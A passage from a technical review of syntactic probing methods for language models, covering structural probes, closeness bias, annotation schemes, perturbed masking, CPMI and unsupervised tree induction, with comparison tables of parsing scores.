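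### Words that stand close together

Closeness between words is a better documented shortcut. To measure the bias towards nearby words, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the structural probe and the Polar Probe on 11,827 sentences of English web text, using Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They then tested the probes on about 80,000 artificial sentences designed to vary distance in the sentence and depth in the tree separately.

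| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

The adverbs lengthen the gap between "mouse" and "moves" without adding another noun. A distance of just three words lowered the share of recovered subject–verb links by about 40 percentage points. The probe also did worse on deeper links. In ordinary text, links whose head was ten levels down were no easier to recover with the probe than from the raw vectors. Distance had more influence than depth when the two conflicted. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest but also adjacent, and the probe found them more often than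 the outer pairs.

Even one prepositional phrase can cause the probe to make errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tends to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". A spanning tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra link displaces a correct one. The probe parsed more of these sentences incorrectly than correctly. The problem was milder in BERT, whose vectors can include context from both sides of a word.

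The errors depend on grammatical number as well as closeness. The Polar Probe was more accurate when the nearer noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". The distances are the same with "cat" and "cats", so the difference in accuracy must come from number. The vectors help it rule out a noun that doesn't agree with the verb, though the probe still often picks the nearer noun.

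Vigneaux and colleagues also used their separate scores for 42 grammatical relations to study closeness. Passive auxiliaries and fixed phrases such as "up to" were recovered best, while adverbial clauses were recovered poorly. Frequency doesn't explain the difference, because the training data contains nearly as many links for adverbial clauses (6,210) as for passive auxiliaries (7,448).

To explain the differences, they fitted a regression with three predictors: the mean log distance between the two words, the spread of that log distance, and the variety of head words. They measured variety with an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. If a relation has two equally common heads, its entropy is 1 bit when the heads are unrelated, 0 when they are interchangeable, and about 0.4 when their similarity is 0.5.

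| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Average log distance | Spread of log distance | Variety of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.74 | −0.25 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.61 | −0.23 | +0.19 | −0.07 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.70 | −0.22 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | −0.22 | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.75 | −0.19 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences | 0.20 | −0.00 | −0.06 | +0.01 |

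With natural logarithms, doubling a relation's typical distance lowers the predicted recovery for BERT by about 17 percentage points, and each extra bit of variety lowers it by 8. In the control, a model trained on shuffled sentences, links are almost equally hard to recover at every distance, so the effect of distance in the other models is not an artefact of the treebank or the scoring.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of the variety of heads as a limit on abstraction. If the vectors encoded "subject of" the same way for all words, this variety should make no difference. This interpretation agrees with the Jabberwocky result, although a regression over 42 relations can't establish causation.

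Clausal complements show that the probe does more than join nearby words. In "I think he needs cookies", for example, "think" is linked to "needs", the head of the clause that completes it. Links of this kind span the widest range of distances in the treebank, and the probe recovers the long ones about as often as the short ones.

(Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, built trees from the attention weights of two multilingual models without fitting anything to annotation. Reordering words inside phrases or moving whole clauses changed the scores little, while shuffling all the words changed them a lot. The two milder changes leave many neighbours together, so closeness could explain this as well.)

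How much this counts against the probe depends on the link. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the probes do far better than a baseline built from word distance, so the closeness of linked words can't account for the overall score, and most links can still be extracted. But long and deep links are the ones that distinguish a hierarchy from a chain, and for many of them even the claim that they can be extracted is weak.

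The source of the bias is unclear. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour such links. The model may also encode distant links less well, or in a form that a linear map can't recover. Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend training the probe on sentences with more long links, which would help to separate these explanations.

### People use meaning and closeness too

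A defender of the probes can answer that human readers have the same tendencies. Vigneaux and colleagues cite research finding that sentences become harder to process as the distance between head and dependent grows. People also make agreement errors when another noun comes between subject and verb, especially if the sentence is ungrammatical. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the Polar Probe, too, makes more errors when the verb form is ungrammatical. If people use meaning and closeness to parse sentences, the fact that a model does so too does not prove that it lacks syntax.

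The Jabberwocky experiment is open to this reply because it had no human participants. Without knowing how much accuracy people would lose on the same sentences, we can't say whether a 15-point loss is large.

Readers have little trouble with "The keys to the cabinet are big", but a single prepositional phrase of that kind is enough to cause errors in the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore call the similarity to human readers superficial. The reply is also a better defense of the model than of the probe. Even if a model with a good grasp of grammar would still rely on meaning and closeness, a model with little grasp of grammar could rely on them too and get a respectable UUAS on ordinary text. The score can distinguish the two models only if the test includes sentences where those shortcuts lead to the wrong parse.

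### Two schemes for the same sentences

Some of the structure a probe finds may come from the annotation scheme, since a different scheme might have scored just as well. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues fitted the probe to two schemes in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words more prominence. For "chased the cat from the room", UD attaches "room" to "chased" and "from" to "room", while SUD attaches "from" to "chased" and "room" to "from".

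They used DirProbe to extract directed trees from multilingual BERT and from a separate ELMo model for each language, and scored the trees by UAS. UD had a higher average score than SUD from BERT's layer 3 upwards. The gap was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese it was more than 10 points. The scores leaned towards SUD in Basque and did not clearly favour either formalism in Finnish, Korean and Turkish.

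The treebanks differ greatly in size, but cutting them all to 3,664 sentences left the gap almost unchanged. SUD trees are not harder to parse in general either. A full parser that also retrained BERT reached a UAS of 89.9% on UD and 89.6% on SUD, which is not a significant difference.

Tree height, the length of the longest path from the root to any word, did predict the gap. Function words add levels to SUD trees, and the number of levels depends on how often a language uses them.

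| Language | Average height, UD | Average height, SUD | Better fit for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, strongly |
| Italian | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, strongly |
| Basque | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |
| Korean | 3.86 | 4.07 | no clear preference |
| Turkish | 3.01 | 3.37 | no clear preference |

Across the 13 languages, UD's advantage tended to be larger where SUD trees were taller relative to UD trees (correlation 0.82). UD links are slightly longer on average (3.14 words, compared with 3.00 for SUD), and differences in link length did not predict differences in score, so the closeness of linked words does not explain the advantage.

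Kulmizev and colleagues describe the result as a preference of the models for UD. It could equally be a limitation of the probe, which has trouble with deep trees under any scheme. The full parser's results support the probe explanation, because the parser started from the same BERT and had no such trouble with SUD. However, training the parser also retrained BERT, so these results don't settle what the original vectors encode.

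The result makes a good score weaker evidence that the model has learned the scheme's own analysis. Both kinds of tree can still be extracted from the same vectors. In Russian, for instance, the BERT probe did nearly as well for SUD (69%) as for UD (71%).

### A difference the annotation does not contain

The vectors may also encode grammatical distinctions that the scheme leaves out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* looks for one based on phases, a concept from Chomsky's minimalist programme. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages, and a phase is a part that the grammar closes off once complete, so that later operations can reach only its edge. The study tests three kinds of question, which differ in the clause after the main verb.

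| Question | Tree distance between "him/he" and "eat/ate" | Distance in words | Change in probe distance from the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | 2 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | 1 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

The researchers trained structural probes on a UD treebank and applied them to 1,000 sets of such questions in 13 left-to-right models. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The changes in the table are medians for each model over the layers with a significant effect. In all 13 models, the distance grew for "him to eat" and shrank for "he ate" at most layers.

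A probe that perfectly recovered UD distances would show no change. The extra word "to" could explain why the distance is longer in "him to eat", but not why it is shorter in "he ate", since those words are adjacent in both the first and third questions. The study's explanation is that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors.

The shortening is compatible with phases, but the theory doesn't firmly predict it. On the study's analysis, "he ate" contains one phase boundary, which should push the words apart, and lies inside another phase, which should pull them together. The theory doesn't specify which effect is larger. Agreement is a simpler candidate, because only the third question has a subject that agrees with a tensed verb, and the researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't rule it out. The effects are also small compared with the probe's errors. It estimates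 the distance in the first question at around 2 to 3, when the true distance is 1.

The same-verb control tests a different explanation, that the meanings of the main verbs "see", "expect" and "think" cause the changes. It uses "expect" in both of the longer questions, giving "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The question with "him to eat" still had the longer distance in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39. But it also still has the extra word "to", so distance in words predicts this ordering too. The more telling result, the shortening for "he ate" compared with the first question, became a slight lengthening in 4 of the 13 models, so the main verb seems to matter.

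The study then uses activation patching, a method that changes a model's internal vectors. The model reads "What did she expect him to eat?", but the researchers replace its vector for "expect" at an early layer with the vector for a verb like "think" from a matching question. The words stay the same, so the presence of "to" cannot cause any change in the distances. The researchers measure the distance between "him" and "eat" and the distance between "what" and "him", which had been largest for questions with "think". If the probe is sensitive to phases, the patch should shorten the first distance and lengthen the second. Putting the vector for "expect" into a question with "think" should do the reverse.

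All four changes went the predicted way in 8 of the 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. In three more models, both distances moved as predicted, but only for one direction of patching. Swapping in another verb of the same class had no consistent effect and never changed a distance by more than 0.17.

The researchers argue that only a structure specific to each pair of words could move the two distances in opposite directions. But "what" comes before the patched verb, so in a left-to-right model its vector cannot change. Any change in its distance to "him" must come from the vector for "him", and a vector that moves away from one neighbour can easily move towards another. Patching the verb at an early layer is also much like giving the model the ungrammatical question "What did she think him to eat?" Ungrammaticality alone would not explain why the effects reverse with the direction of patching,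 but an expectation about what kind of clause follows "think" or "expect" would, whether or not the model represents phases.

The patch shows that the main verb affects how far apart the probe places later words, even when their tree distance is fixed. This doesn't challenge the claim that UD trees can be extracted. But it is evidence against the claim that the probe isolates the structure in its training trees, because the probe's distances also depend on something those trees leave out, which could be phases, agreement or what the main verb leads the model to expect.

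## Impact between words: perturbed masking

The structural probe needs annotated trees to find its matrix, so it is always unclear how much the matrix learned from them. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting no parameters. They hide words from BERT, measure how its predictions change, and build a tree from the changes. They use the annotations only to identify each sentence's root and to score the resulting trees.

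### Measuring one word's impact

BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and perturbed masking gives it the same task. The impact of word *j* on word *i* takes three steps to measure:

1. Replace word *i* with the mask symbol, run BERT, and record the output vector at position *i*. BERT uses this vector to predict the hidden word.
2. Mask word *j* as well, run BERT again, and record the vector at position *i* again.
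3. Compute the distance between the two vectors.

If *H*(*S* without *i*)ᵢ is the vector from the first step, the impact is

*f*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) = *d*( *H*(*S* without *i*)ᵢ , *H*(*S* without *i* and *j*)ᵢ )

Word *i* stays hidden throughout. If BERT's input included it, the word's identity would probably dominate the vector, and hiding a neighbour might hardly change that vector.

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of *d*. The first, Dist, is the Euclidean distance between the vectors. The second, Prob, is the probability BERT gives the correct word in the first step minus the probability it gives that word in the second. If BERT gives "chef" a probability of 0.20 in "The [hidden] ran" and 0.05 once "ran" is hidden too, the impact of "ran" on "chef" is 0.15. Prob can be negative, because hiding a word sometimes makes the correct answer more likely. It also doesn't measure changes that affect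 only the other candidates. If hiding a word made "waiter" more probable than "dog" but left "chef" at 0.20, Prob would be zero but Dist would not.

BERT splits some words into pieces, so Wu and colleagues mask all the pieces of a word together. They average over a split word's pieces to measure the impact on it, and use its first piece to measure its impact on other words.

Doing this for every ordered pair of words gives the impact matrix. The matrix below is for "The chef ran", with invented numbers. Suppose the vector for "chef" is (6, 2) when only "chef" is masked, (6, 0) when "chef" and "The" are masked, and (3, −2) when "chef" and "ran" are masked. The distances from the first vector to the other two are 2 and 5, which fill the middle row.

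| Word whose vector moves | "The" also masked | "chef" also masked | "ran" also masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 3 | 2 |
| chef | 2 | – | 5 |
| ran | 1 | 3 | – |

The matrix isn't symmetric. Hiding "ran" moves the vector for "chef" by 5, while hiding "chef" moves the vector for "ran" by only 3.

Computing the 380 impacts in a 20-word sentence takes 210 runs of BERT, 20 with one word masked and 190 with two. Only 190 double maskings are needed because one run with both "chef" and "ran" masked gives the second vector for each word. The number of runs grows with the square of the sentence's length, whereas the structural probe, once fitted, needs one run per sentence.

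Wu and colleagues looked at the matrices before building any trees. In a sentence that ends with "this will be a little different", hiding "different" strongly affects the words just before it, and the annotated tree makes "different" the head of the other words in that clause. The same sentence contains "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", where "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but the impacts between "media" and "transitions" are much larger than those between "on" and "transitions". Distance alone would not produce this difference, but it fits the phrase structure, in which "media transitions" is a unit.

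### From impacts to a dependency tree

The example of "different" suggests that a head has a large impact on its dependents. A candidate tree's score is then the sum, over all words except the root, of the impact of each word's head on that word. If "ran" is the root of "The chef ran", there are three possible trees.

| Head of "The" | Head of "chef" | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| chef | ran | 3 + 5 = 8 |
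| ran | ran | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| ran | The | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The first tree scores highest, and it is the correct one. Longer sentences have too many possible trees to list, so Wu and colleagues use two standard algorithms that find the best one.

The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm starts by giving every word except the root the head with the largest impact on it. In the example, "The" picks "chef" and "chef" picks "ran", and the tree is finished. Sometimes the choices form a loop. If the impact of "The" on "chef" were 5.5 instead of 2, "chef" would pick "The" while "The" still picked "chef", and neither would connect to the root. The algorithm then treats the loop as a single unit and looks for the cheapest way to attach it to the rest. Moving "chef" to "ran" costs 0.5 and moving "The" to "ran" costs 1, so "chef" moves. (Kulmizev and colleagues use the same algorithm in DirProbe to turn the structural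 probe's distances and depths into directed trees.)

The Eisner algorithm considers only projective trees, in which no two links cross when drawn above the sentence. It finds the best tree for every pair of neighbouring words, then for every stretch of three words, and so on, building each longer stretch out of shorter ones. Links can't cross because each piece covers an unbroken stretch of the sentence. Most English sentences satisfy this restriction, but "Yesterday a chef arrived who cooks soup" doesn't, because the link between "Yesterday" and "arrived" crosses the one between "chef" and "cooks". Chu-Liu/Edmonds could find that tree because it allows links to cross.

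### Scores on dependency trees

Wu and colleagues tested the uncased version of BERT-base on two sets of English sentences. The first is PUD, a treebank of 1,000 sentences in the Universal Dependencies scheme. The second has 7,422 Penn Treebank sentences of at most about ten words, converted to the same scheme.

| Method | UAS, PUD (%) | UAS, short sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 10.2 | 16.9 |
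| Chain, previous word as head | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Chain, next word as head | 35.0 | 49.5 |
| BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds, Dist | 33.2 | 51.5 |
| BERT, Eisner, Prob | 34.1 | 52.7 |
| BERT, Eisner, Dist | 41.7 | 58.6 |

The best combination is 31.5 points above untrained BERT on PUD but only 6.7 above the better chain. Wu and colleagues conclude from this small lead that most of the relations they recover are simple and local. The lead on PUD is larger under more lenient metrics. UUAS is 52.1%, against 39.9% for the chain, and NED, which accepts several alternative heads, is 69.6%, against 41.2%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT has its own syntax, which doesn't follow the treebank's conventions.

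A closely related measure gives a clearer picture of which links the method finds. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, mask words in the same way but compare the logarithms of the two probabilities:

CPMI(*w*ᵢ; *w*ⱼ) = log [ *p*(*w*ᵢ | *S* without *i*) / *p*(*w*ᵢ | *S* without *i* and *j*) ]

Contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI) measures how much seeing one word raises the probability of another, given the rest of the sentence. A fall in probability from 0.20 to 0.05 counts the same as a fall from 0.004 to 0.001, since both are by a factor of four, whereas Prob gives 0.15 for the first and 0.003 for the second.

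Hoover and colleagues added the two impacts for each pair of words, used the Eisner algorithm to build trees from the sums, and scored the trees by UUAS on 1,700 sentences of the Penn Treebank.

| Source of the numbers | UUAS (%) | Links between neighbours found (%) | Other links found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 22 | 34 | 10 |
| Word2Vec | 39 | 59 | 19 |
| BERT-base | 46 | 72 | 21 |
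| BERT-large | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| Chain | 49 | 100 | 0 |

BERT-large finds four fifths of the links between neighbouring words, but hardly more of the links between words further apart than a random baseline does. About 72% of the links in BERT-base's trees join neighbours, compared with 49% in the annotated trees. This bias towards neighbours is weaker in XLNet, a Transformer trained to predict words in random orders. Hoover and colleagues suggest that this training makes its predictions depend on a wider set of words. The pretrained models have similar overall scores, but their trees share only 25% to 48% of their links.

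The scores may be low because the effect of word meaning hides the effect of syntax. "Ravens" predicts "flew" much better than "pigs" does, though the syntax is the same. Hoover and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting the hidden word's part of speech instead of the word itself, which required training a small classifier on top of the model. BERT-base reached 48% and BERT-large 45%, so removing the word's identity from the prediction made little difference.

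The chain is also a weaker baseline in some languages than in others. With a multilingual BERT, CPMI trees scored higher than the chain in German (46% against 42%) and Spanish (48% against 45%) but lower in Korean (49% against 58%) and Turkish (48% against 55%). It would be hard to argue from these results that impact follows dependency links in general.

### Phrases

To find phrase structure, Wu and colleagues use an algorithm called MART, which splits a sentence from the top down. It tries every place to cut the sentence in two and picks the one that leaves high average impact within the parts and low average impact between them. It then cuts each part in the same way until only single words remain.

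On the invented matrix, cutting after "The" leaves "chef ran" together. The average impact is 4 within that pair and 2 across the cut. Cutting after "chef" gives 2.5 within "The chef" and 2.75 across. The first cut is better, so MART wrongly groups "chef" with "ran" instead of with "The". The same matrix gave the correct dependency tree, so the tree recovered depends on the algorithm as well as the matrix.

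MART's F1 on the standard Penn Treebank test section is 42.1% in the paper's table of results but 41.2% in its later discussion, probably because the 42.1% comes from a version of the algorithm biased towards right-branching trees, where each word combines with everything after it. Wu and colleagues included this bias to match earlier parsers, and they report that F1 drops by 0.9 points without it, which equals the difference between the two figures.

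Right-branching trees, which use no model, score 39.8%. *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of MART's score comes from the algorithm by feeding it other inputs.

| Trees | F1, short sentences (%) | F1, test section (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| MART on random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Right-branching | 56.7 | 39.8 |
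| MART on BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| MART on distances from the annotated tree | 67.0 | 50.1 |

The last row uses Roark-Hollingshead distances, which give each pair of neighbouring words a number for how high in the tree the smallest phrase containing both is. In "My dog is cute", the number is 1/4 for "My" and "dog", which form a phrase, and 3/4 for "dog" and "is", whose smallest shared phrase is the whole sentence. Niu and colleagues prove that these numbers determine the whole tree if every phrase has two parts, yet MART gets only 50.1% from them. It gets 29.7% from random vectors, so the algorithm both limits the score and accounts for a good part of it. BERT adds about 12 points over random vectors on the test section and 6 on short sentences.

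Niu and colleagues also found that MART's trees resemble right-branching trees (F1 of 56.1% on the test section) more than the annotated ones. The comparison is a little unfair because MART always makes two-way splits, as right-branching trees do, while many annotated phrases have three or more parts, so MART could never match the annotation completely. Their other check, which compares impact with Roark-Hollingshead distance, is more damaging. If impact reflects phrases, neighbouring words in the same small phrase should have a high impact on each other and a low distance, so the two measures should have a strong negative correlation. The average correlation was weak and positive, between 0.15 and 0.30. This check covers only neighbouring words, whereas MART uses all pairs, so it doesn't rule out that more distant pairs help.

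BERT's small advantage appears in only some kinds of phrase. MART finds more noun phrases than right-branching trees do (44.6% against 25.0%) and more prepositional phrases (50.6% against 42.4%), but fewer verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%). Wu and colleagues highlight clauses that open with a word like "because". MART finds 51.9% of these, more than three times the score of ON-LSTM, a network with a built-in bias towards nested structure. But right-branching trees find 68.8%, so this result is poor evidence that BERT's vectors encode clauses.

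### Relations between clauses

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to stretches of text longer than a word. They masked a whole stretch, averaged the vectors of its tokens, and measured the impact of one stretch on another. They tried this on SciDTB, a collection of scientific abstracts in which annotators linked clause-like units into dependency trees. In this experiment, they did not supply the root.

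| Method | UAS (%) | Adjacent units (%) | One unit between (%) | Two units between (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 6.3 | 20.4 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| BERT, Eisner | 34.2 | 61.6 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds | 34.4 | 63.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Chain, previous unit as head | 41.5 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 |

The chain scores 7 points higher because main clauses usually come before the clauses that depend on them. BERT's trees are far better than those from the untrained network, but nearly all of the improvement is on adjacent units. When one unit separates head and dependent, the untrained network does just as well. Wu and colleagues suggest that BERT may do well on adjacent units because it was trained partly to judge whether one sentence followed another.

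### What remains without fitted parameters

A parameter-free probe can't memorize a treebank. Annotation could at most guide the choice among three combinations of algorithm and distance, which is less than 2 bits of information. The structural probes behind the 2019 scores have between about 590,000 and 1.05 million adjustable parameters. But the choices Wu and colleagues had to make still affect the result by about as much as BERT's lead over the chain baseline.

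Wu and colleagues used annotation most directly for the root of each tree. The impact matrix doesn't identify the root, so they took it from the treebank, for the baselines as well as for BERT. They expected this to raise their scores slightly. Fixing a tree's root also fixes the direction of every link, because each link points away from the root. A link can still have the wrong direction where the tree's shape differs from the annotated one, as with "on Sunday", where the predicted path from the root reaches "on" first.

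In a later experiment they chose the word with the largest row sum in the matrix as the root. By their definition of *f*, that is the word on which the others have the most impact. The idea that heads have an impact on their dependents would instead suggest choosing the word with the largest column sum. In the invented matrix the row sums are 5, 7 and 4, so the rule picks "chef". The best tree then makes "ran" a dependent of "chef", and UAS falls from 100% to 33%, although both links still join the right words.

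The choice of distance measure also affects the score. On PUD, replacing Dist with Prob lowers UAS from 41.7% to 34.1%, just below the chain. The definition of impact doesn't determine which measure is right, and Wu and colleagues made Dist their default because it scored better on both treebanks. With the logarithmic version, CPMI, the rules of probability make the information that "chef" gives about "ran" equal to the information that "ran" gives about "chef". A perfectly consistent model would therefore have a symmetric CPMI matrix, which could not show which of two words is the head. BERT's matrices are somewhat asymmetric only because its training doesn't make its predictions consistent in this way.

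Switching from the Eisner algorithm to Chu-Liu/Edmonds, with nothing else changed, lowers UAS from 41.7% to 33.2%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to English having few crossing links. The Eisner algorithm bans crossing links, so its designer has built in knowledge about language, and Hoover and colleagues' results with random scores suggest how much this helps. A random tree on 20 words gets about 10% of undirected links right. The Eisner algorithm run on random scores gets 22% right and finds 34% of the links between neighbouring words, because a tree without crossings has to contain many short links. Hoover and colleagues found little difference between trees with and without the ban, possibly because they used symmetric scores and ignored direction.

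### Comparing the scores of the two methods

The 52.1% from perturbed masking can't be compared directly with the structural probe's 79.8% and 82.5%, because the studies differ in too many ways. The gap of about 30 points therefore doesn't show that a fitted matrix recovers more of the model's syntax, or that it adds syntax the model doesn't represent.

| | Perturbed masking | Structural probe |
|---|---|---|
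| Test sentences | PUD, 1,000 sentences | Penn Treebank test section |
| Annotation scheme | Universal Dependencies | Stanford Dependencies |
| Root | taken from the annotation | not needed for UUAS |
| Annotated sentences for fitting | none | about 40,000 |
| Model | BERT-base, uncased | BERT-base and BERT-large, cased |
| UUAS of the chain (%) | 39.9 | 48.9 |
| UUAS of the method (%) | 52.1 | 79.8 and 82.5 |

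The chain uses no model, yet it scores 9 points higher on Hewitt and Manning's data, so the treebank and scheme clearly affect the score. If the supplied root has any effect, it is in the opposite direction, because it helps perturbed masking.

Hoover and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison because they used the same corpus and scheme as Hewitt and Manning (though the development section, not the test section) and supplied no root. Their scores of 46% for BERT-base and 47% for BERT-large are about 34 and 36 points below the structural probe's. Part of this gap may arise because CPMI is a weaker measure than Dist. On PUD, CPMI reached 43%, 9 points less than Dist, though with a different BERT. If Dist had the same advantage on the Penn Treebank, it would still score about 25 points below the structural probe. So most of the difference between the methods is probably real.

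That still doesn't settle what causes it. The matrix may have learned part of the task from its 40,000 sentences. But it is also applied to a middle layer, where information may have little effect on the prediction of a hidden word. A result from Hoover and colleagues supports the second explanation. They measured CPMI in an LSTM trained both to predict words and to reconstruct the Penn Treebank's trees, and in a copy trained only to predict words. The first model presumably had more information about syntax, but its UUAS was 45%, compared with 44% for the second.

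When reviewers called the scores underwhelming, Wu and colleagues replied that the method gives a lower bound on BERT's ability to parse without supervision. That seems fair, provided readers don't take a low bound as evidence that BERT lacks syntax.

The untrained-model baselines test only whether each method could get its score without a trained network. Perturbed masking could not, since its UAS with untrained BERT is 10.2%. That is close to what noise would give, because random numbers reach a UUAS of 22% on PUD, and if about half of those links pointed the right way, UAS would be around 11%. The supplied root and the ban on crossing links therefore can't explain perturbed masking's score of 41.7%. The structural probe reached 59.8% on the untrained LSTM layer, so a large part of its score requires no trained contextual layers. This makes the 17 points that training adds to ELMo the more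 relevant figure.

The chain baseline, which links neighbouring words, scores 35.0%. An untrained BERT has not learned even that neighbouring words matter, so the chain is the harder baseline for perturbed masking. The trained model beats the chain by 6.7 points of UAS or 12.2 of UUAS. The 31.5-point rise over an untrained BERT therefore doesn't show that perturbed masking finds more learned syntax.

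### Models that read from left to right

The structural probe needs only a model's vectors, so Agarwal and colleagues could apply it to GPT-2, where their best layers matched those of earlier work. Perturbed masking, however, relies on BERT's ability to fill a gap from both sides. A left-to-right model predicts each word only from the words before it, so there is no need to mask word *i*, but hiding a later word can't change the prediction. Half of the impact matrix would be zero, including the impact of "ran" on "chef" in "The chef ran", which is the largest number in that example.

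A version for these models also needs a way to hide word *j*. They are usually trained without a mask symbol, and an unfamiliar symbol could disturb the prediction for reasons unrelated to the missing word. Deleting the word instead moves all the later words forward. The matrix also has only one number per pair, so it can't show which word has more impact on the other. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) deals with the same problem in attention weights, which also exist in only one direction in a left-to-right model. For each word, it chooses as head the word with the strongest attention link to or from it. The same rule could be applied to impacts.

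Hoover and colleagues tested a partial version with LSTMs that read from left to right, computing CPMI from the preceding words only. An ordinary LSTM reached 44%, compared with 49% for the chain. These networks were trained only on the Penn Treebank's training sentences, so they are a poor guide to larger models.

Recovering the missing half of the matrix would require the model to see the later words before predicting the earlier ones. *Perturbation* (2026) reports the same limit for another method, which trains a model on one altered example and checks which other words the change carries over to. That method works on left-to-right models except where the relevant context follows the word. The paper suggests echo embeddings as a possible remedy. These are computed by giving the model the same text twice, so that the embedding of every word in the second copy can reflect the whole sentence.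 For perturbed masking, the words would have to be masked in both copies, or the model could copy them from the first. Nobody seems to have published such a version for large left-to-right Transformers.

Masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps, are an easier case because they predict from both sides, as BERT does. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) already uses nearly the same measurement on them. It takes two masked positions, reveals the correct word at one, and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the probabilities of all candidate words shift at the other. The paper does this to find out whether a position is ready to be filled in, and it builds no trees. An impact matrix for such a model would need only the full sentence as context and a run for each pair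 of words.

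## The model's own structure: trees induced without annotation

The best trees from perturbed masking give 41.7% of the words in the PUD treebank the head that its annotators chose. Wu and colleagues don't regard the other heads as mistakes, because their method uses no annotated trees and there was no reason to expect it to reproduce the annotators' decisions. They argue that its trees show the "natural" syntax that BERT learned from plain text. They add that the score is a lower bound on BERT's ability to parse, and that the trees are useful for another task.

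### What the score is a bound on

A mismatch with the treebank isn't always an error. When perturbed masking makes "on" the head of "Sunday" in "It closed on Sunday", the result differs from the treebank but matches an annotation scheme from 2003.

But the lower-bound argument is hard to reconcile with the natural-syntax argument. Suppose BERT has its own trees and they agree with the treebank on 30% of heads. A perfect method for finding them would score 30%, and a method that scored 41.7% would have added something that isn't BERT's. The score can only be a lower bound on how many of the annotators' heads someone can recover from BERT without fitting parameters. Even for that purpose it is a little too high, because Wu and colleagues took each sentence's root from the annotation.

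In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) looked for a higher bound by building spanning trees from the statistical dependence between words in a masked language model. They report a UUAS of 58.74%, compared with 55.91% for an unsupervised parser from 2004. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) lists both scores for Penn Treebank sentences of up to ten words. But Hoover and colleagues quote 63.7% for the 2004 parser on sentences of that length, so it isn't clear that the masked model is ahead.

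It is hard to say what result would count against the natural-syntax claim. Trees that matched the treebank would have been evidence that BERT has syntax, but the mismatch is taken to show that BERT has a syntax of its own. Obtaining a tree is not evidence either, because the algorithm returns one for any matrix, including a matrix of random numbers.

The claim can be tested if it makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the treebank. For example, if BERT has one natural tree for a sentence, small changes in the method should not alter it much. But switching from the Eisner algorithm to Chu-Liu/Edmonds lowers UAS by 8.5 points, so at least 8.5% of the words changed heads. Switching from Dist to Prob changes at least 7.6%. The true figures are probably higher, because a word can also move from one wrong head to another. Wu and colleagues preferred the version that agreed best with the treebanks,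 which is a questionable criterion if the treebanks aren't the standard.

A natural tree should also stay the same when one word replaces another of the same kind, such as "waiter" for "chef" in "The chef ran". Wu and colleagues did not try such substitutions, but they tested whether the trees are useful.

### The sentiment experiment

The task is to decide whether a review is positive, negative or neutral about a particular thing it mentions. "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great" is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. Wu and colleagues used an existing network, PWCN, that gives more weight to words close to the thing being judged. Closeness can be measured as the number of edges between two words in a syntax tree. In a Universal Dependencies tree, "salads" is one edge from "great" and two from "hated", so "great" counts for more when judging the salads.

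They ran the network with trees from the supervised parser spaCy, with trees from BERT, and with chains. They also ran a version that uses positions in the sentence instead of a tree. For BERT's trees, they took the root from the impact matrix and added a preference for short links. The scores are averages over five runs, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers.

| Source of closeness | Laptops, accuracy (%) | Laptops, macro-F1 (%) | Restaurants, accuracy (%) | Restaurants, macro-F1 (%) |
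|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LSTM) | 69.63 | 63.51 | 77.99 | 66.91 |
| Position in the sentence | 75.23 | 71.71 | 81.12 | 71.81 |
| Chain | 74.39 | 70.78 | 80.82 | 72.71 |
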